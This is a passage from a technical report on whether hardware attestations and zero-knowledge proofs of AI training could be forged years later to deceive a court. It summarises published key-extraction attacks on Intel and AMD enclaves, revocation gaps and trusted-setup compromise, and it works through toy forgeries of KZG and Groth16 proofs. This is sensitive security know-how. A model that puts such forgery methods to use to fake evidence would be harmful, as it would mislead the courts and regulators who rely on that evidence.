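The forger still has to get the content right:

- The measurement must belong to a program that existed in 2027.
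- The security version must not be newer than the claimed date.
- The certificate should belong to a machine that the developer owned or rented in 2027. A key that a stranger posted online would point to the stranger's machine.
- The digest of the final weights must match the model that the developer released.

An outsider might fail on one of these points, but the developer has the old software, the purchase records and the weights. It needs only the key from one of its own machines.

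### Leaks that researchers have demonstrated

In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used software alone to extract attestation keys from Intel's own enclaves, then forged attestations with them. They wrote that the keys affected millions of devices. At the time, Intel used group signatures, in which many machines share one public key and a signature hides which machine made it. A single stolen key therefore cast doubt on the whole group. Intel patched the flaw, and according to its *Attestation Services*, SGX now supports only ECDSA attestation, in which each certificate identifies one machine.

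In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they obtained an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. The machine had Intel's fully trusted status. On one blockchain-based storage network, the key would let a computer fake proofs that it was storing files. A false training record would similarly misrepresent the work a computer had done.

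In October 2025, some of the same researchers extended the result to TDX and newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). They again spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. They obtained the certification key, one level above the key targeted in WireTap, from a machine with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, says this takes about 15 minutes. It adds that one forged TDX attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as UpToDate.

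The team also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as its own. It then ran a language-model application without enclave protection while passing Nvidia's checks. The Nvidia attestation was genuine, and nobody had stolen an Nvidia key. But the link between a graphics processor and a particular server depends on software in the server's enclave, and a forger with an Intel key can forge evidence that this software is running. This matters for training because graphics processors do most of the arithmetic. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that people already use enclaves to train proprietary AI models. In 2031, the dishonest developer could get a genuine attestation from any suitable Nvidia chip and file it with a forged Intel attestation dated 2027.

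Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, so this result alone doesn't let anyone forge an AMD attestation.

In 2026, it became possible to forge attestation reports for an older AMD generation without special equipment. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and its firmware, which a server's owner already has. With the root seed, a forger can sign reports for any firmware version. Shen and Qin disclosed the two parts of their attack to AMD in January and April 2026 and published the code. They also cite a 2021 physical attack that extracted seeds from several AMD generations, including Milan.

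Other recent attacks, such as Fabricked and StackWarp in 2026, interfere with an AMD enclave while it runs. They can make the machine sign a false record, but unless they also expose a key, nobody can use them in 2031 to add a record to an archive from 2027.

### Physical attacks and the owner of the machine

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail the day it was published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of Xeon server processors that the attack affects and repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

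This position is defensible for a cloud customer who wants to protect data from hackers and from the cloud company's software, and who trusts the company to keep intruders away from the machines. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's security model assumes the host's software is hostile but that whoever physically holds the hardware will not attack it.

If the 2027 developer owns its servers, it holds the hardware, makes the claim, and gains if a false claim passes. The vendors' threat model therefore leaves out the party that a court or regulator has most reason to suspect. The developer also doesn't have to get past guards, because it can take one server to a laboratory and tell the staff that the server needs repair.

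A regulator could demand attestations from every server in the run, which would make forgery take more work. If the run used 10,000 graphics processors, eight to a server, the forger would need keys from 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes per server, extracting them with one set of equipment would take about 13 days of continuous work. More people would also know about the forgery, and one of them might talk. But the expense would be trivial compared with the cost of training a large model.

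An attestation from rented servers is better evidence than one from servers the claimant owns, provided the server owner has no stake in the claim. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. A physical attack there would need several people and would probably leave traces. Google does have a stake when it trains its own models in its own data centres, because it is then making the claim itself.

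A plain Intel attestation doesn't show where the machine was. The essay's example is a TDX machine at Google. Google publishes the firmware, so anyone can run it in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same. Amazon and Microsoft add their own signatures. Intel's published standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, lets any operator sign a statement that it controls a given machine, but the tools had not shipped when the essay appeared. An endorsement from an independent cloud company would help the 2027 developer, but the developer's own signature would add nothing.

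Hardware changes have closed some routes of attack. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for one kind of memory manipulation and reports the result in the attestation, but Shen and Qin report that a later attack, Battering RAM, evades checks of this kind. AMD's newest processors also hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues got around this with physical access. Intel has indicated that no software update can fix the memory encryption in its current chips, so a full repair requires new chips. A better chip in 2029 would protect records made from then on, but the 2027 attestation would still depend on the chip that signed it.

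AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that no action was necessary because their attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed in 2021. Asad and colleagues note that AMD patched the initial flaw. But the flaw is in start-up code that AMD can't rewrite in chips it has sold, and an owner can put the old firmware back. AMD relied on attestation to expose machines that run old firmware. Someone with the root seed can make an attestation show whichever firmware version the verifier wants to see, so the patch doesn't stop a machine's owner from deceiving a court.

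### What revocation does to old signatures

A vendor that learns of a stolen key can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers who check the list then reject signatures made with that key. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key and told verifiers to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. It also warned that the checking tool distributed with the bot used an older stored list and would keep accepting the forgeries.

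This works for a bank server deciding today whether to trust a machine. But suppose that in the 2037 dispute, the developer's key leaked in 2031 and Intel revoked it in 2032. The publisher's expert uses the latest revocation list that names the key and rejects every attestation from that machine, including genuine ones from 2027. The developer's expert uses the list from 2027 and accepts every attestation, including forgeries from 2031. Both procedures are defensible, but neither can separate the genuine attestations from the forged ones.

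The internet standard for revocation lists has an optional field for the date a key was compromised. Intel's 2020 specification shows no such field. Even if Intel added one, the expert would still need to know when the developer's machine made the signature, and the attestation doesn't contain that date. The internet standard also lets an issuer drop a revoked certificate from its list after the certificate expires. A certificate from 2027 would expire around 2034, so the list current in 2037 might contain no record of the leak.

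Security-version updates, by contrast, let a verifier check whether a machine has the patches for known vulnerabilities, as Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* explains. Before one such update, Intel told operators of affected Xeon servers to get new certificates and customers to refresh their stored verification data. After an update, the machine signs under a new certification key, and verifiers can reject the old version.

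Verifiers can't sensibly reject the old version in old records. It was the current version in 2027, so every honest record from that year lists it. Rejecting the version would exclude all of those records, and making an exception for records dated 2027 would let in backdated forgeries.

The status that a verifier reports also depends on the data it uses. For twelve months after an update, Intel lets verifiers use either the new data or the data from before the update, so two verifiers can disagree on the same day about whether a machine is up to date. An expert in 2037 has to choose data from the claimed date, and "UpToDate" then means only that the machine had its patches. Its key could still have leaked, since TEE.fail extracted a key from a machine with that status.

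For Milan, requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help, because the root seed can be used to derive the attestation keys for every version. To be safe, a verifier must either reject attestations from the whole processor generation, including those from honest owners whose seeds haven't been compromised, or find other evidence about who had access to the machine.

Recovery on Intel servers also protects only future attestations. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, and verifiers that check for an ownership endorsement of that new identity will reject forgeries made under the old one. The 2027 attestation carries the old identity, so the reset can't make it trustworthy again.

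### Why nobody can date the first extraction

If the court knew when someone first extracted the key, it could trust any record that provably existed before then. It will seldom know that date, because copying a key doesn't change it or stop it from working in its machine. Shen and Qin's attack is a partial exception, since it permanently changes the chip's fuses. An examiner who still has the chip in 2037 might discover the alteration, but not the year it happened.

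Someone may have found an attack method before it was published. Intel began selling the first processors vulnerable to TEE.fail in January 2023, almost three years before the paper came out. The gap is longer for AMD's Milan processors, which went on sale in March 2021. AMD disclosed the underlying flaw that November, and the software attack became public in May 2026. A Milan root seed could have leaked at any time in those five years, and the physical attack was already known for most of that time.

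An attacker can also steal the key before the machine reaches the developer. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post by Elod on Intel's support forum, raises this problem. An attacker could extract a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installs it, and use the key much later. Locks and cameras in the new data centre would provide no evidence of the theft. A theft from the vendor's store of root secrets would leave no trace at the machine either.

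A signed record is safe from a key leak if it provably existed before the earliest date the key could have leaked. If the first proof that it existed dates from after the leak was discovered, the signature is very weak evidence. If that proof falls between those two dates, the signature's strength as evidence depends on who could have had the key.

When the developer owns the machine, it could have extracted the attestation key as early as the day of delivery. Suppose the servers arrived in 2026, the training run ended on 1 April 2027, and the record is used in a trial ten years later. The developer could have extracted the key before the run began, so even an independent timestamp from 1 April 2027 wouldn't prove that an enclave made the record. It would show that the developer had fixed its account by that date. That makes a lie harder, because the developer would have had to foresee, ten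 years before the trial, which facts it would need to hide.

The court must then estimate q, the chance that a developer with a false claim would have obtained a key and forged this record. In the earlier copyright example, the judge put the odds that the developer had trained on the archive at 4 to 1. If an honest developer would almost certainly have such a record, the attestation changes those odds to 4q to 1, and the developer wins if q is below one quarter. A developer that rented its servers from an independent company with guarded buildings might persuade a judge that q is that low. A developer that owned its servers, could have extracted the key in an afternoon for $1,000, and had a valuable model at stake would need other evidence.

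## What happens to past proofs when a trusted setup is compromised?

A proof of training doesn't depend on a chip, so a stolen attestation key can't be used to forge it. But some proof systems begin with a trusted setup, and anyone who still has the secret from that setup can prove false statements. If the secret is exposed, every proof that any developer made with the same public parameters is in doubt, whereas a leaked Intel attestation key puts only one machine's records in doubt.

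### Why a proof system needs a secret

Proof systems turn a computation into equations between polynomials, expressions such as X² + 3. For a training run, these polynomials are too large to compare term by term, so the verifier compares them at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, and real systems choose from about 2²⁵⁵ points, so a false equation almost always fails the check. But a prover who knows the point in advance can pick wrong polynomials that agree there.

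KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, use one fixed number τ for everybody and hide it using an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The notation [a] means a fixed starting point added to itself a times. Computing [a] from a is easy, but the scheme assumes that computing a from [a], the discrete logarithm problem, is practically impossible. Anyone can still add hidden numbers, because [a] + [b] = [a + b], and a function called a pairing lets a verifier check one multiplication.

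*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a setup in which the organisers pick τ at random, publish [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on up to [τᵈ], and then discard τ. A developer can combine these values into [p(τ)] for any polynomial p of degree up to d, without knowing τ. This single curve point is the commitment, and on the curve in Sharma's protocol it takes 48 bytes, however large the polynomial is.

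The developer may later want to prove that p(z) = y for some point z. If the claim is true, X − z divides p(X) − y without a remainder. The developer calculates the quotient q(X) and publishes [q(τ)] as the proof. The verifier then uses the pairing to check, on the hidden numbers, that

p(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − z).

### A forgery modulo 101

A small example can show the whole scheme if all arithmetic is modulo 101 and each curve point is written, without brackets, as the number it hides. If the secret is 7 and the polynomial is p(X) = X² + 3, the commitment is p(7) = 52.

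The true value at 2 is p(2) = 7. The quotient is (X² + 3 − 7)/(X − 2) = X + 2, and the proof is its value at the secret 7, which is 9. The verifier accepts because 52 − 7 and 9 × (7 − 2) both equal 45.

Now suppose a dishonest developer wants to claim that p(2) = 50. An honest calculation would need a polynomial q with

q(X) · (X − 2) = X² + 3 − 50.

No such polynomial q exists, because at X = 2 the left side is 0 for any q, but the right side is 7 − 50 = −43, which is 58 modulo 101.

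Someone who knows that the secret is 7 needs only a number π with π × 5 = 52 − 50 = 2, not a polynomial. Modulo 101, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. So π = 2 × 81 = 162, which is 61 modulo 101. The verifier calculates 61 × 5 = 305, which is 2 modulo 101, and accepts the false value.

Each of the 101 possible values has exactly one proof that passes, but without the secret, a developer can find only the proof of the true value. The forger needed 1/(7 − 2) = 81. KZG's security depends on the "strong Diffie–Hellman" assumption that nobody can compute [1/(τ − c)] for any c from the published powers of τ.

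A training proof built on KZG ends with a few commitment openings, so someone who can open a commitment to any value can make the remaining checks pass. Forging a proof also takes very little computation, because a forger with the setup secret can skip the training calculation. The heavy computation an honest prover needs to process every training step therefore does not deter forgery.

The commitment also stops being binding, because someone who knows the secret can find another polynomial that gives the same commitment. X + 45 also equals 52 at 7, so a developer that published the commitment 52 in 2027 and learned the secret in 2031 could claim that it had originally committed to X + 45. If the developer had published an ordinary hash of its dataset instead, it could still forge a proof about that dataset, but it couldn't swap the dataset for another.

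Sharma's training protocol uses a version of KZG for polynomials in several variables, with one secret and one part of the proof per variable. The extra secrets don't add protection, because a forger who knows a single secret can set the other parts of the proof to zero and solve for the one that remains.

### One setup per program, or one for all

Groth16, a proof system that Jens Groth published in 2016, has proofs of just 128 bytes but needs a new setup for every program. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes the setup's two phases. Phase 1, often called "powers of tau", produces hidden powers of a secret, and many projects can share the result. Phase 2 combines this result with one circuit, the program written as equations, and adds another secret. A forger who learns the secrets of either phase can prove false statements about that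 circuit.

KZG needs only a universal setup, whose parameters work for every program up to a maximum size. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that uses such parameters. The developer first proves its training steps, then uses the same parameters to prove its answers to questions about the committed data and weights.

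If the 2027 developer used Groth16, it would need a new phase 2 each time it changed the model's architecture. Few others would have a reason to take part, and the developer would gain from keeping the secret. A universal setup attracts outside participants who need the parameters for their own projects.

Some of those projects also hold money that could be stolen with forged proofs. The cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash uses Groth16 with parameters from an early stage of a ceremony that is still open to new participants. It held about $491 million in December 2026, according to White's *Assume it's cooked*. Anyone who knew the secret from that stage could have taken all of it, so the untouched money is some evidence that nobody knew it. It isn't strong evidence, because a developer that wanted to deceive a court might not risk a theft.

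### How a ceremony divides the secret

In a multi-party ceremony, each participant multiplies the secret by their own random factor, so that nobody has to trust a single person to delete it. Suppose the first participant picks 3 and publishes [3], [3²] and so on. The second picks 36 and multiplies the first value by 36, the next by 36², and so on. The secret is now 3 × 36 = 108, or 7 modulo 101. Each participant knows only their own factor.

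Recovering the secret requires every factor, so one honest participant is enough to protect it. If the second participant deletes the 36, for example, the first can't find the 7 even with help from everyone who joins later.

Setup ceremonies have grown much larger since 2016, when the cryptocurrency Zcash used six participants. The public ceremony that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rely on had more than 75 participants when they wrote, and Ethereum's KZG ceremony collected more than 140,000 contributions in 2023.

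If each participant independently had an even chance of keeping a copy, the probability that all six copies survive would be 1/64. With 75 participants, it would be about 3 × 10⁻²³. But participants often run the same software, and if its random numbers are predictable, an attacker can work out all the factors however many participants there are. For a large ceremony, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes like this.

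Some setups are updatable, so anyone can add a factor later, but this protects only proofs made with the new parameters. If a regulator joins in 2029, a proof from 2027 still depends on the earlier participants. A regulator that joins before the training run and deletes its factor doesn't have to trust anyone else. Two states in a compute agreement could each contribute a factor, and neither could then forge a proof without the other, as in Simmons's scheme for nuclear test monitoring.

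### What an expert can check in 2037

A well-run ceremony leaves a public transcript with the parameters after each contribution. Each contributor also supplies a short proof that they knew their factor and applied it to the previous parameters. If the transcript survives, the 2037 expert can check that:

- every contribution built on the one before it, so nobody discarded the earlier factors and started afresh
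- the published values really are consecutive powers of one hidden number
- the verification key in the developer's file comes from the end of this chain and, for Groth16, belongs to the circuit that the developer says it used.

None of this shows that anyone deleted a factor, because deletion leaves no trace others can examine, and a participant who kept a copy would have published the same values.

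The expert also can't tell how many people contributed. Snarkjs, a widely used program for Groth16 setups, lets contributors type in any name, so one developer could make 75 contributions under 75 names in an afternoon. One of the six participants in the 2016 Zcash ceremony used the name "John Dobbertin", and the public learned only in 2022 that he was Edward Snowden. Independent evidence of who took part, such as signed statements or video recordings, has to date from the time of the ceremony.

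### A secret kept from the start, and one exposed later

If the 2027 developer ran the setup alone and kept the secret, it could forge a proof on the day the training run ended. Even a perfect record of when the proof was made wouldn't show that it was genuine.

Suppose that six participants each kept a backup of their factor and that a thief finished copying all six in 2031. The thief could not have forged a proof before then, so the theft does not cast doubt on a proof that provably existed in 2027. A developer that was one of the six could still have forged that proof if it colluded with the other five.

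A setup secret has one large advantage over an attestation key here. The chip needs its attestation key for as long as it signs attestations, so a thief can come for it in any year. Nobody needs the setup secret once the setup is over. If even one participant destroyed their factor in 2026, a burglar in 2031 will find nothing to steal. (The secret is still present in hidden form in the public parameters, and a quantum computer might extract it.)

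The court's decision again depends on q, the chance that a developer with a false claim would have forged the record. With the proof, the judge's odds against the developer in the copyright case are again 4q to 1. If the developer ran the setup alone, q might be 0.9, which gives odds of 3.6 to 1, and the publisher wins. If the parameters came from a large ceremony with a 1% risk of a shared failure, q is 0.01, the odds fall to 1 to 25, and the developer wins.

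Examining the proof itself won't help the judge estimate q, because the zero-knowledge property that protects the developer's data also makes a forgery impossible to recognise. Cryptographers prove that Groth16 has this property by showing that someone with the setup secret but no witness can produce proofs with exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones.

### The Zcash flaw

A setup can fail even if every participant follows the procedure correctly. Zcash lets people hide payment amounts and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that these payments don't create money. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found a mistake in the published method for generating Zcash's parameters. The setup produced extra values that the proof system didn't need, and a cheating prover could use them to bypass one of the checks, turn a valid proof of one statement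 into a proof of another, and create coins from nothing.

The extra values were in the public transcript of the 2016 ceremony. The company took the transcript offline and said it had deleted it by accident. Zcash moved to Groth16 and new parameters on 28 October 2018, two years after its launch. The company rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs before disclosing the flaw on 5 February 2019. It said it had found no evidence of counterfeiting, but as zkSecurity notes, nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

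Zcash can limit the damage because the amounts that enter and leave its old pool of hidden coins are public, and the network doesn't let more come out than went in. Training proofs have no similar total for a court to check. If the 2027 developer's parameters turned out to contain a similar mistake, the proof's early date would help only if the court found that the developer couldn't have known about the mistake in 2027.

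### The Groth16 losses of 2026

In February 2026, two cryptocurrency projects lost funds because their developers never ran the last step of the trusted setup. According to zkSecurity, these were the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems.

Groth16's check is simple enough to follow with plain numbers. A proof consists of three curve points, A, B and C. The verification key contains α, β, γ and δ, and the verifier calculates x from the public part of the statement. In terms of the hidden numbers, the proof passes if

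A · B = α · β + x · γ + C · δ.

A forger can copy α and β from the verification key and use them as A and B. The products A · B and α · β then cancel, so the forger only needs a C with x · γ + C · δ = 0. Normally this is hard because nobody knows how γ and δ are related. But snarkjs initially sets both to the same placeholder value and relies on phase 2 contributions to change δ. If nobody contributes, γ and δ stay equal, and C = −x solves the equation. For example, with α = 3, β = 5, x = 20 and γ = δ = 1, the forged proof modulo 101 is (3, 5, 81), and both sides of the verification equation equal 15.

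zkSecurity demonstrated this with a small circuit for proving that one knows two factors of a number. Its script forged a proof for 999 without using any factors, and snarkjs accepted it.

The first victim was Veil Cash, a privacy pool in which users deposit 0.1 ether at a time and withdraw it with a proof. The attacker made 29 withdrawals with invented deposit identifiers in a single transaction and emptied the pool of 2.9 ether, about $5,000. A few days later, on 26 February according to *The $1.8M FOOM Club Exploit*, the lottery Foom lost funds through the same mistake. Two groups of white-hat hackers took the funds to keep them from thieves. Estimates of the amount vary, presumably because most of it was in Foom's own token. zkSecurity puts it at about $1.4 million and Rekt's *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) at $2.26 million. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* values the amounts the two groups took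 at $320,000 on the Base network and $1.84 million on Ethereum.

Foom had offered a bounty of about $500,000 since June 2025, and the faulty verification key was public. If a mistake can survive that long with so much money on offer, a similar one in a developer's compliance archive could also go unnoticed.

The 2037 expert can check for this mistake by comparing γ and δ in the verification key. If they are equal, anyone could have forged the 2027 proof from the first day, so an honest developer loses its evidence through carelessness. If someone instead kept the setup's secret, the key would not show it. Similar faults can also occur outside the setup. While adapting a training proof to linear regression, Sharma found and fixed a verifier that didn't check whether the claimed prediction errors matched the labels.

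### Which training proofs depend on a setup

Researchers have built training proofs both with and without a setup secret. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combines the proofs of all iterations so far into one, so the final proof doesn't grow with the length of the run. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead groups similar calculations from different layers and training steps and proves them together. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) uses a STARK, a type of proof that relies on hash functions. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, covers only a finished checkpoint's test score.

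| System | What it proves | Setup secret | Main assumption | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* | Every training iteration on committed data | Depends on its polynomial commitment | Depends on its polynomial commitment | 10 million parameters, batches of 16: 22 minutes per iteration, 1.36 MB proof, 103 ms to verify |
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Forward and backward passes of each training step | None | Discrete logarithm | 10 million parameters, batches of 64: under 1 second per step |
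| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training steps, then answers to an auditor's questions | Universal with KZG, none with inner-product arguments | Strong Diffie–Hellman or discrete logarithm, plus a secure hash | Image classifier, one image: 47.5 to 328 seconds, 10 ms to verify. Full audits from $10 (recommender) and $108 (image classifier) |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | A committed checkpoint's score on an auditor's test | None | Discrete logarithm | Main operations only: 41 to 59 seconds at 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds at 13 billion, under 0.5 seconds to verify |
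| STARK, by Ray and El Jazmi | Back-propagation | None | Secure hash | Proving time grows linearly with the computation, checking time logarithmically |
| Regression protocol, by Sharma | Training steps of linear and logistic regression, and which records came from a data owner | One secret per variable | Strong Diffie–Hellman | Up to 23 features: about 3 seconds and 80 KB per step, 500 ms to verify |

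Kaizen takes 22 minutes per iteration for a model with only 10 million parameters, so proving a run of 100,000 iterations would take about four years. Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of just under 15 minutes per iteration. zkDL takes one second per step and would need 28 hours for the same number of steps. zkLLMPoT handles far larger models because its proof leaves out the training.

A system without a setup secret can still have a trapdoor. zkDL and zkLLMPoT use Pedersen commitments, which combine a message m and a random number r with two public curve points, [1] and [h]. The commitment is [m + h · r], and nobody is supposed to know h. If h were 7, a developer that committed to the message 10 with r = 5 would publish [45]. If it knew h, it could later claim that the message was 3 and r was 6, because 3 + 7 × 6 is also 45. A developer that chose [h] itself might know h, but it can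 rule this out by deriving the point from a hash of some public text. The expert can repeat that calculation in 2037, whereas no such test can show that a setup secret was deleted.

The developer also needs a proof it can keep and that others can check later. In Confidential-DPproof, an earlier system that Liang and colleagues include in their comparison, the auditor has to stay online for about 100 hours and gets no proof that others can check. The verifier in zkDL also supplies random numbers during the exchange. A saved transcript proves nothing to anyone else, since someone who knew the random numbers beforehand could have fabricated it. The usual remedy is to compute these numbers from a hash of the statement and the messages so far, as Sharma's protocol does.

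The 2027 developer can choose between two versions of ZkAudit. The KZG version relies on a ceremony for the curve BN254. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports the foundation's warning that this curve is vulnerable to today's computers. The version with inner-product arguments has no setup secret that anyone could have kept, although it also depends on its underlying curve. Its proofs take longer to check, but that hardly matters to an expert witness with months to prepare.

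## What would quantum computers or new mathematics do to elliptic-curve evidence?

Attestations and most of the training proofs built so far depend on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. Someone who could solve it could forge both of the 2027 developer's files without opening a server or finding a setup participant who kept part of the secret.

### The problem behind both files

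The discrete logarithm problem is to find a from [a], the curve's starting point added to itself a times. Computing [a] from a takes only a few hundred steps, even if a has 78 digits, because a computer can double the point repeatedly.

In an ECDSA signature, the kind that Intel and AMD use, the attestation key is a secret number d, and the certificate contains the point [d]. To sign a report with digest e, the signer picks a random number k, calculates the point [k] and takes a number r from its x-coordinate. The signature consists of r and

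s = (e + r · d) / k.

The verifier knows neither d nor k, but can calculate the point [(e + r · d) / s] from the public values. For a valid signature this point is [k], so its x-coordinate gives r. Anyone who can work out d from [d] can calculate a valid s for any report.

The best published method for ordinary computers needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to break a well-chosen 256-bit curve. A cluster of 10,000 graphics processors, each doing a billion steps per second, would take about 10¹⁸ years.

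In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for quantum computers. It uses the function

f(a, b) = [a] + b · [d] = [a + b · d],

which anyone can calculate without knowing d. If a rises by d and b falls by 1, the result stays the same. With d = 7, for example, the pairs (20, 5) and (27, 4) both give [55]. An ordinary computer tries one pair at a time and would almost never find such a match. A quantum computer can apply f to a superposition of all pairs, and interference then makes a measurement likely to reveal the pattern of the matches, which gives d.

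Intel's keys use a 256-bit curve called P-256 all the way up to the root. AMD's chips sign with the larger P-384, but the AMD keys above them use RSA, an older scheme that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. Nvidia and Amazon also use P-384. The proof systems KZG and Groth16 need special curves with a pairing, such as BN254 or BLS12-381. Shor's method works on all of these curves, and it also factors the numbers used in RSA.

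### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, are error-prone, so a quantum computer has to combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1.

In March 2026, a group led by Google published new estimates for attacking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) describes two versions of the attack. The first needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the second at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 superconducting physical qubits if about one operation in 1,000 fails. At 15 microseconds per gate, the first would take about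 23 minutes and the second about 18. An earlier estimate by Daniel Litinski, for a quantum computer that uses light, required about 9 million physical qubits.

Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. They published a zero-knowledge proof that they have a circuit of the stated size for adding curve points, the part of the attack that needs the most computation, and that it gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs. The last layer of this proof uses Groth16, so someone with a quantum computer somewhat larger than the one they describe could forge it.

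On the same day, the Californian start-up Oratomic published estimates for computers that use single atoms as qubits. Its smallest design has 10,000 physical qubits and would take three years to solve the problem on a 256-bit curve, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. A version with 26,000 qubits would take ten days.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Time for one 256-bit key |
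|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Babbush and colleagues, superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Oratomic's small design, neutral atoms | 10,000 | 3 years |
| Oratomic's faster design, neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Google's Willow processor, in operation | 105 | Can't run the attack |
| Largest neutral-atom array, built in 2025 | 6,100 | Not yet used for computing |

Holding the array's 6,100 atoms in place is much easier than calculating with Oratomic's 10,000 for three years, although the two numbers look close. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that the small design mostly combines techniques that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the faster one needs further inventions.

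The long running times would matter to a thief trying to intercept a Bitcoin payment, because the network takes about ten minutes to record it. A forger of training records can wait years, because the developer's certificate contains the public key from the start. A developer that begins a three-year calculation in early 2034 can have the secret key in time for a trial in 2037.

Nobody can confidently say when such a machine will exist. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set out the federal government's migration plan in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (June 2026). He wrote that no such computer is known to exist, but that one may arrive in the coming decade. The 2027 developer's European documentation duty ends in October 2037, so the machine could arrive while the developer still needs its files. The medical assistant's records may matter until 2062,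 so the developer should assume that the machine will arrive while those records are still needed.

Better algorithms have also brought the date closer without any new hardware. Estimates of the physical qubits needed to break a common RSA key size fell from tens of millions to one million in 2025 and 100,000 in February 2026. Oratomic estimates 10,000, although the calculation would take 120 years. Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers have studied attacks on RSA far more than attacks on elliptic curves, so attacks on curves may have more room to improve.

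### The curves that proof systems use

The detailed estimates apply to curves like secp256k1. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimate for the curves used in proof systems, but they expect breaking BN254 to take only moderately more computing resources. BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, so some parts of the quantum computer's memory would have to be 50% larger. They still expect the first machines that can break 256-bit curves to be able to break BLS12-381 too.

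A larger curve gives little protection for the same reason. Their method needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, so P-384 would take roughly 1,700. The running time grows with about the cube of the curve's size, so an attack that takes 18 minutes on a 256-bit curve would take about an hour on P-384. A 1,024-bit curve would need almost 5,000 logical qubits and take 64 times as long as a 256-bit one. Babbush and colleagues warn that there may be little time between the first breaks of 256-bit and 1,024-bit curves. AMD's and Nvidia's attestations might therefore outlast Intel's by a few years, or hardly at all.

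### One calculation that breaks every proof

A quantum computer could also recover a setup secret that every participant in the ceremony had honestly destroyed. Babbush and colleagues call this an "on-setup" attack. Against KZG commitments it works as follows:

1. The attacker takes the points [1] and [τ] from the public parameters.
2. A quantum computer runs Shor's algorithm on them once and outputs τ.
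3. The attacker checks the answer on an ordinary computer by calculating [τ].
4. With τ, the attacker can open any commitment to any value on a laptop, as in the forgery modulo 101.

The number of participants makes no difference, because the attacker recovers the product of all their factors directly. The same single calculation would break a ceremony with six contributions or Ethereum's, which had more than 140,000.

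The attacker can also share the secret. It fits in 32 bytes, so a laboratory employee could text it to a friend. A developer who gets the secret can forge a proof without a quantum computer. Even if a court knew in 2037 that only four organisations owned a suitable machine, it couldn't tell how many people had the secret.

For Groth16, the attacker needs one calculation per program. In the verification equation,

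A · B = α · β + x · γ + C · δ,

the forger can again copy α and β from the verification key. In setups made with snarkjs, γ keeps its public starting value of 1, so only δ is secret. Once a quantum computer has found δ, the forger sets C = −x/δ and the last two terms cancel. With α = 3, β = 5, x = 20 and δ = 7, the forged proof modulo 101 is (3, 5, 26), because 20 + 26 × 7 = 202 = 2 × 101.

A developer that uses its own Groth16 circuit has a small advantage, because a forger who has broken someone else's circuit has to run the quantum computer again to break the developer's. That doesn't help much if the suspected forger is the developer itself. If the attacker instead recovers the secrets from the shared first phase of the setup, every circuit built on it is exposed.

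### Why systems without a setup are exposed too

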